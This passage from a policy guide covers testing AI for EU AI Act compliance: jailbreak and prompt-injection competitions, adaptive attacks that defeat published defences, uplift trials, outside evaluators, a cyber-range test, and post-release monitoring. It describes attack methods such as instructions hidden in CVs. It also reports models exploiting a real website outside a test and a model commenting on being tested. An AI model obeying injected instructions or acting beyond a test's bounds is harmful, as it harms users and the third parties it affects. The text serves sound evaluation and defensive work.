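Emmerson's team also checked how stable the scores were. It rewrote each question in four ways that should not change the underlying request, then placed it in a simulated work setting with documents and a conversation history. It left the original wording out of the final score because models may have seen the published questions during training. When the team counted each question at its lowest score instead of its average, the models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some fall was inevitable, since the lowest of several scores can never exceed their average, but a fall this large means that models often handled one version of a request safely and another badly.

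Some of the variation may come from the rewriting itself, since a human rater judged that only 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm. Rewrites of manipulation questions preserved it least often. A provider that cites such a benchmark should report both the average and the worst-case score, and its own check that the rewritten questions still test the same thing. The team does not present its index as a measure of legal compliance. Of the 21 dashboard users it surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

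### Retesting after a change

The main advantage of an automated suite is that a provider can rerun it under the same conditions, so a difference in results between two versions of a product probably comes from the change the provider made.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test of filters that check what users send to a model and what it answers. Anthropic trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It then sent 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. No human team could repeat a test of this size after every update. Anthropic also used 5,000 real conversations to check whether the filters blocked harmless requests, and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage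 points, which was not statistically significant.

The maker of a hiring tool could build a smaller suite from ordinary CVs and copies altered to mislead the tool. The maker could run the suite before each update and compare the results with the thresholds it set under Article 9. An auditor could rerun the same files and should get similar figures.

The same stability makes a suite less informative over time, because developers fix the weaknesses it exposes and its questions may end up in training data. A product that passes year after year may do well only on attacks it has already met, so someone has to keep adding new ones.

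### Large red-team exercises

Public competitions are one source of red-team evidence. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran one against AI agents, models that can carry out tasks with tools such as email or payment systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, describes 44 simulated workplaces in which participants tried to make an agent break its rules, for instance by disclosing a patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

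| Exercise | Participants | Effort | Result | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 successes | $171,800 |
| Indirect prompt injection competition, results published in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes | $40,000 |
| Anthropic's bug bounty on prototype filters | 183 active, of 405 invited | About 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 offered |
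| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | More than 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed every question, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |

The agent competition paid less than $3 in prize money per success. That figure excludes the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging disputed results. The British and American AI institutes helped judge those results. According to Gray Swan, 161 people won cash prizes.

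About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues instead report an average success rate of 12.7%, because they count by user session. The average was 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The indirect rate is more relevant to the maker of a hiring tool, because applicants write the CVs that the tool reads.

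*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition devoted to indirect attacks. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Success rates across 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

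These percentages are poor forecasts of what would happen in real use. Participants could see the conversation they were inserting text into and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers would have that information. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, and participants chose which models to attack. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message.

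An auditor may learn more from how the successes accumulated than from the final success rate. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition closed, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked. A provider can plot the same curve for its own red team. If the team was still finding new failures at a steady pace on the last day, the provider stopped the exercise before the team had found most of them.

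Gray Swan repeated the indirect-injection competition several times up to August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report calls a new three-week bounty, aimed at agents as companies sell them, the largest challenge of its kind so far. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

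### Anthropic's filters and the limits of a clean result

In a harder kind of test, testers had to get past Anthropic's filters with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic considers these the most dangerous jailbreaks because making a weapon involves many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

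Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a two-month bug bounty in which testers tried to get a prototype to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. No tester got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result did not apply directly to a product Anthropic could sell.

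A software error made one submission look at first like a universal jailbreak. The error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a filter had flagged its answer. A provider that tests only its filters would miss this kind of error, so the file should include attacks on the whole product.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had planned a five-day test, it could have reported that the system withstood every attack.

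Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company did not fix weaknesses during the week. Both points are fair, but because they also apply to the earlier bounty's successors and to most red-team exercises, they justify recording the conditions rather than discounting the result.

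*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer designs. Participants in a bounty sent one design 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. A footnote adds that expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A file containing only the bounty result would have been accurate but seriously misleading. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the paper's final design in more than 1,700 hours.

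The same paper shows that comparing two robust systems may prove little. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older filters and two in 226,000 queries to a redesigned system, so the new rate was about half the old. But if both systems were equally robust and every query were independent, a difference at least this large in the new system's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Red-team queries are far from independent, because testers build on what they have just learned, so the comparison is even weaker.

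Some testers measure an attacker's effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A regulator can compare this cost with what a particular kind of attacker could afford, which is difficult to do with a percentage.

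### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Human testers change their attacks when a defence stops them, whereas an automated suite usually replays attacks designed earlier, often against a different product. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this difference matters. The team, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

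The inventors of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on the wording or arrangement of prompts let through about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. Against a model trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detection filters failed against 71% of adaptive attacks.

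The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because there were hundreds of them and only one had to succeed in each case. It still suggests that in 2025 a provider could not safely replace people with an automated attacker.

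Automated attackers have since become more important. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI built one to find prompt injections and make GPT-5.6 more resistant to them, but considered it too effective to release. Such an attacker combines the main strengths of human teams and test suites, because it can adapt and can be rerun after every update. However, nobody outside the company can repeat the test while the attacker remains private. To check such results in a compliance file, the AI Office would need secure access to the attacker, or at least complete logs.

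Nasr's team tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately did not measure how much effort that would take. The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, feedback that an ordinary user would not see. The results do not mean that all defences are equally weak. Anthropic's filters, which were not among the 12 tested, withstood thousands of hours of adaptive attack before anyone found a universal jailbreak. Many of the published defences had probably never faced a serious adaptive test before.

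In a compliance file, fixed tests can support the claim that a product resists a list of known attacks and that the latest update has not reopened old weaknesses, but not that it resists people who study it and adjust. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk that submits only fixed tests has therefore left out much of what Article 55 means by adversarial testing. The maker of a hiring tool has more freedom over its methods, but the outsiders its system must resist under Article 15 will also adapt.

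Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly which defences are in place. For a small company, this could mean hiring a skilled tester for a week or two, explaining how the tool screens CVs and allowing repeated attempts. The company can then add every successful attack to its automated suite. Gray Swan's organisers did the same on a larger scale, collecting 4,700 attacks from one competition and 2,679 from the other. They keep most of this material private so that developers cannot simply train their models to pass the tests.

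### What controlled trials measure

A successful jailbreak shows that a model gave an answer it should have withheld, but not that the answer was correct or that anyone could use it. In Anthropic's exercises, the graders compared each answer with what an unprotected model would have produced, so even a perfect score meant only that the filters had failed. To study whether the unprotected model would help someone do harm, researchers instead measure "uplift", the improvement in what people achieve with access to a model.

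*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

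The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant in the full group. Cell culture came closest to significance, at 69% with models and 55% without.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is therefore some evidence against a very large improvement in novices' completion rates, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

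Other measures suggested a modest benefit. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure even when they did not finish, which a provider that recorded only success or failure would have missed.

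### Why alarming answers may not help a novice

Red-team and trial results can differ because of who is using the model. An expert tester asks precise questions and notices wrong answers, which novices often cannot do. In the trial, models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the central tasks. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

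Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants used the models poorly despite four hours of training, and forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better on cell culture.

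Finally, a trial accounts for what people could have done without a model. A red team may regard a detailed answer as a serious failure even if the same information can be found with a few searches. The trial's control group had internet access, so the comparison measured only what the models added.

The results look very different when the task stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on biology questions and coding problems. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval it gives is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times as high and still a large effect. On one benchmark, which asked for long answers about virology, the two groups did about equally well.

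*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. If that is right, a trial with only novices could miss the people whom models help most.

Red-team evidence is still relevant despite these findings, because a provider needs to know both whether its safeguards work and whether the underlying model is dangerous. If a trial finds little uplift, a jailbreak is less urgent, but only for the kind of user, task and model in the trial.

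The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet. The trial ended in August 2025, and its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Developers have released several generations since. A newer model may no longer make the errors that held participants back, and people are becoming more practised at using such tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models, or for models connected to software that automates laboratory work. A provider that cites the trial for a new model would have to explain why the obstacles participants met in 2025 still exist.

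Controlled comparisons are much easier for a narrow product. The maker of a hiring tool can submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name or age and compare the scores. It can also give recruiters a set of applications, including some with manipulated CVs, and randomly choose which recruiters see the tool's ranking. This would test whether they notice the tool's mistakes or accept them, which neither a benchmark nor an attack on the software can show. The applicants can be invented, so the experiment need not affect anyone's chance of a job.

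### What the Code requires of the tests

The Code of Practice lets signatories choose their methods and lists benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies among the options. But it also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed test suite is not enough on its own. Appendices 3.2 to 3.4 set out how thorough the evaluations must be.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A test that does this badly makes a model look safer than it is. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques, which may include giving the model more computing time, better prompts, extra tools or further training. Their elicitation must match both the skill of likely misusers and the way they expect customers to use the model, including any tools it will have. A provider that sells a model with extended reasoning would therefore struggle to rely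 on results from a competition that switched extended reasoning off. The biology trial measured what novices with four hours of training could draw out of a model, which is useful evidence about novices but does not meet the standard for a risk that involves skilled attackers.

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider relies on a safeguard to argue that a risk is acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard, including under attack. Suppose a provider concedes that its model could help someone build a chemical weapon but argues that its filters reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Its argument then depends mostly on the filters, so they need the most demanding tests. The provider must consider whether they work as planned, whether someone could circumvent or disable them, and how likely they are to become less effective. Anthropic's 128-token error is an example of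 a safeguard that did not work as planned. The results of Nasr's team suggest that a provider cannot use fixed attacks to determine whether someone could circumvent a safeguard.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience, development of a recognised evaluation method, and three years of relevant work. Teams must also have enough information, computing power and engineering support, and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Engineering support matters because a software bug or an unnoticed refusal can make a dangerous model appear incapable.

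Teams must also have enough time. The Code indicates that at least 20 business days is adequate for most risks and methods, though this is not a fixed minimum. The 2025 agent competition happened to span 20 working days, while Anthropic's public demonstration lasted a week and its first bounty two months. Twenty days is probably enough for a suite and a serious red-team exercise, provided the team has access to a nearly finished model from the start. An auditor should therefore ask how many of those days the testers had with the version that went on sale.

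A laboratory trial like Hong's would take too long. The sessions alone took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last one. A provider that wants such evidence will usually have to run the trial on an earlier model and then argue that the result still applies. An automated test suite can help check that argument within days. If it shows that the earlier model often recommended the wrong materials and the new one rarely does, the provider can no longer rely on the old trial.

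## Tests by independent outside evaluators

Any of these tests is more credible if someone with no stake in the result runs it. A provider testing its own model knows that a bad result could delay the release. Even honest staff make choices about how to count, how to judge and when to stop that can change the result, and they decide which tests go into the file. An auditor who reads only the finished file cannot tell whether the staff made these choices before or after seeing the data.

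In-house testers know the model well, can examine its internals and may work on it for months. An outsider with one week and an ordinary customer's access may find much less. But an outsider can refuse to give a verdict, as one evaluator did when a model kept commenting on the test. A provider's own team would find that much harder with a launch date approaching.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

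The duty to use outside testers comes from Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, not from Article 55, and applies only to providers that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had said it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

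Signatories must have the model tested by qualified, independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside test for cyber offence does not cover biological weapons.

A provider does not need an outside evaluator for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would materially raise it. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Small gains in capability do not matter if they leave the risk essentially unchanged.

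This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the provider has already assessed. The developer of a new leading model will rarely be able to use it, because the new model will normally score higher. However, the reference model does not need to have had an outside test. Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can be the reference, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

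The Code also excuses a provider that looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The provider must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty from the lack of outside evaluation when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify the fee, timetable or access that the call must offer, so a provider could fail to find anyone because its terms were poor. An auditor should ask to see the call and the replies.

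To qualify, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and, if they will see trade secrets, agree to protect them. The provider must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, on the same terms as its own evaluation teams. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activations, raw output probabilities and hidden reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may also need the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.

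The words "adequate" and "appropriate" give the provider a lot of discretion. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot, for instance, adjust a model's activations to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The Code is stricter about the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers, which the provider may not store or analyse without express permission. Otherwise the provider could train the model on the prompts, and the evaluators could not reuse them.

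### What counts as independent

The Code's glossary defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The provider must also have no control over the evaluator's conclusions, and there must be contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest.

The definition allows a developer to pay an evaluator, as long as the evaluator does not depend on the developer. A testing company that earns 5% of its income from one developer could probably meet the definition, while one that earns 60% would have trouble. The Code sets no percentage, so the provider should record the fee, roughly what share of the evaluator's income it represents, and whether any of it depends on the result or the launch date.

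Evaluators depend on providers for access as well as money. A research group that publishes on unreleased models needs developers to keep inviting it, and a developer can stop without giving a reason. The same applies even to government bodies if they test by agreement and cannot demand the model. The glossary does not mention access, although losing it could hurt an evaluator more than losing a fee.

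Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 requires an outside tester for a high-risk system. The maker of a hiring tool could still apply the Code's definition when choosing a tester. A consultancy would be a poor choice if it helped build the tool or hopes to win the contract to repair it.

### How often developers use outsiders, and on what terms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers in 2025, partly through a survey of the companies. Five reported outside testing. The institute found no mention of any for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though some may have taken place. The figures are a year old and concern models that developers have since replaced, but the comparison gives unusual detail about the terms outside testers received.

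| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Highest level of access | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes | Version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Company approval needed for pre-release tests |
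| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, unnamed | Prompts and answers only, safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body | Version without safety training or filters | Not stated | No approval needed after release |

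The Code's guideline is 20 business days, or four weeks, so OpenAI's longest test would have fallen short. Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators and let them choose their methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the findings. An auditor who read only Google's report would have to trust the company's account of what the outside evaluators found.

OpenAI had the final say over what from the outside tests went into its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, although METR published its full report separately. One of OpenAI's nine evaluators was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. It is doubtful whether an investor's team would count as independent under the Code. Its definition of independence refers to dependence on the provider and does not mention a financial interest in the provider's success.

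The Code improves on these practices in some respects. The provider must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and must either describe the access it gave the evaluators or have them describe it to the AI Office directly. Evaluators also keep control over publishing their findings. But Appendix 3.5 sets no limit on how long a provider may delay publication of a pre-release test, whereas the Code sets one for evaluators who test a model after its release.

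Newer evidence is less detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", and gives failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The full edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, again includes a company survey, with six questions on outside testing before release. The index's grades show which developers do more, but not what share of new models outsiders tested. The AI Security Institute has reported research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, but that count doesn't give the share either.

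The AI Office could calculate that share for the Code's signatories, because each Model Report must either explain the choice of outside evaluator or justify having none. Members of the public cannot calculate it because, as CSET points out, signatories have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Why providers limit access

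Security is probably the best reason for restricting outside evaluators' access. A version of a model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and each additional organisation with access could leak it. The Code therefore requires security measures for tests that need deeper access.

Cyber tests can also cause harm. OpenAI described incidents during outside tests of its models in summer 2026. One occurred at the AI Security Institute, which had compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. The institute said it had deliberately allowed internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have. In another, the testing company Irregular meant to keep a hacking exercise offline, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. According to CyberScoop, the models then exploited a real website as though it were part of the exercise. OpenAI said it would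 review its procedures for outside tests, including how it handles requests for internet access and when a test should stop.

Confidentiality is also a legitimate concern, since outside evaluators see an unannounced product in a pre-release test. There may also be too few qualified evaluators. The 2025 comparison lists both the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as testers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and small groups cannot examine every release at short notice. Smaller providers can ask the AI Office for help finding or supporting evaluators.

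These reasons justify vetting evaluators, making them work on secure premises and delaying the release of dangerous details, but not letting a provider rewrite an evaluator's conclusions. If a provider has removed something from an outside report for security reasons, it can still show the AI Office the complete text.

### The AI Security Institute's test of the Astra models

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a test of three OpenAI models, summarised in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a way into a company network when nobody has deliberately left one open.

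The network, called Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy has three separately administered Windows networks, for general business, management and research. Its defences include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators.

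Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no network account. The institute told it to take control of the Windows systems in the research network by recovering the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, and gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
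| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

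The test also shows how an evaluator can cope with little time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent four working days, 10 to 13 November, testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It had already spent five months building the network. The Code's 20 business days are meant to cover designing, running and analysing a test, so four days with the model may be enough if the evaluator has prepared. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute says it chose automated tests early on, partly because access before release is often short.

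OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two weeks before the institute's report. A provider that cites such a test to justify releasing a model would have to show that it received the results before it decided to do so.

The institute listed several conditions that affect what the result means:

- It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences, but no people or AI systems watching for an attack and responding to it.
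- An error in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge.
- Some Windows protections were off, including one that shields stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the models had no internet access.

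Most of these conditions made the task easier, but some made it harder. A small network without real users offers fewer ways in, and the models could not look things up online as a real attacker could. Thesis9 reports that the institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. They might perform better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide.

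### What the Astra result supports in a provider's file

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The institute's test is relevant to the second condition, and the institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

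| Claim in a provider's file | Support from the test |
|---|---|
| The model meets the "Critical" threshold | Fairly strong, though the router error and missing protections made the target less well defended than intended |
| The model can attack this kind of network more effectively than GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong under the test's conditions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cannot carry out such an attack | Weak, because it might have succeeded with more time, computing power or better prompts |
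| The model can break into a company from outside | Weak, because the router error gave it internal access from the start |
| A company's security staff would notice the attack | None either way |
| The public version's safeguards prevent misuse | None, because the institute had disabled them |
| Outsiders have tested the model for all four of the Code's named risks | None beyond cyber offence |

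Given this result, OpenAI could not plausibly use the common defence that either Astra model is too weak to pose a serious cyber risk. Its case for an acceptable risk has to depend on who can use the model and on safeguards that pass the demanding tests of Appendix 3.3.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's result neither confirms nor contradicts this figure. Checking it would require a different outside test, in which skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards of the version on sale. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests. The institute's result is more relevant to that version, so the file should include a separate assessment of it and explain how OpenAI vets and monitors the people who use it.

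Irregular, a second evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category. These results support the institute's finding of a sharp increase in capability, but they also suggest that a perfect score on Zero Energy does not mean the model can break into every system.

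A perfect score also makes a test less useful for the next model. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier and easier simulated network in three of ten attempts, so later models could still score much higher. On Zero Energy, a stronger successor to GPT-6.2 Astra could only be faster or cheaper. The institute plans a new version with starting points both outside and inside the network, which would measure breaking in separately from what an attacker can do afterwards.

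## Monitoring data from models and systems in use

A pre-release test ends before most people have used the product. Once it is released, users find purposes for it that no tester planned for, and attackers try techniques that did not exist during the test. Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of information about what happens after release. Under Article 3, its purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a provider needs people who can act on the data as well as people who collect it.

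### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They cannot simply wait for complaints, though they may scale the effort to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A hiring tool, for instance, may behave differently once most applicants write their CVs with chatbots.

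Monitoring data must show whether the system still meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so the results of pre-release tests become the baseline. If the maker of a hiring tool set a threshold under Article 9 of one successful manipulation per 1,000 attempts, its monitoring should be able to detect whether real applicants succeed more often than that.

Makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I may build these duties into the monitoring systems they already run under product law, if this protects people equally well. Financial institutions have the same choice for systems such as credit scoring. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), legal commentators regard Articles 72 and 73 as the sharpest post-release duties in any AI-specific regime, although the articles will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk requirements apply.

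### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers post-market monitoring of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signatories must gather information that helps them decide whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether to update the Model Report. This information covers the model's capabilities and tendencies, what its tools and permissions allow, and its effects. A provider that sells its own chatbot or agent must also monitor the model inside that product.

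The measure lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method. A provider that omits an obvious method should record why.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they have chosen, such as a change in who can use the model. If those tests, the monitoring or an incident raises concern, the provider must assess the risk more broadly or deeply, or repeat the full assessment. These checks matter because a model can become more dangerous without being changed, for example if users build better tools around it or discover an ability that the testers missed.

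### How tests and monitoring feed each other

Red teaming tells a provider what to look for in live use, and monitoring supplies failures that the red team did not think of. For a hiring tool, the process could work as follows:

1. The red team hides an instruction in a CV as white text on a white background, and the tool ranks the applicant first. The provider adds a filter and records which variants still get through.
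2. The provider turns the finding into a warning sign that software can detect, such as words in the file that do not appear on the visible page. It decides in advance how many detections should prompt action, and who must take it.
3. The software checks incoming CVs. A reviewer examines those it flags, along with a random selection of the others.
4. The reviewer finds a manipulation that worked. The provider preserves the CV, the score, the product version and the settings before an update overwrites them.
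5. Testers reproduce the failure and vary it to find out how far the weakness extends, so that one live case produces a family of new tests.
6. The provider fixes the weakness, reruns the whole test suite and has a skilled tester attack the fix.
7. The provider searches its stored logs for earlier cases, revises the risk assessment and updates the detection software. It also checks whether the failure counts as a serious incident that it must report.

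Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to use monitoring data in their risk assessment, and Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to use it when they identify systemic risks. The Model Report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification for release would no longer hold. The provider should monitor for each of those conditions. For instance, if the justification depends on a filter, the provider should watch for jailbreaks that get past it.

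Providers often train a model on the failures they find, which can hide the evidence. The Code gives the example of training that makes future instances of the same behaviour harder to identify. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping some of the failures out of training and using them as tests.

### What to put in a monitoring plan before the template arrives

Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to set a binding template by 2 February 2026. It must now issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, the template is now voluntary, which lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. But authorities may receive plans that are hard to compare.

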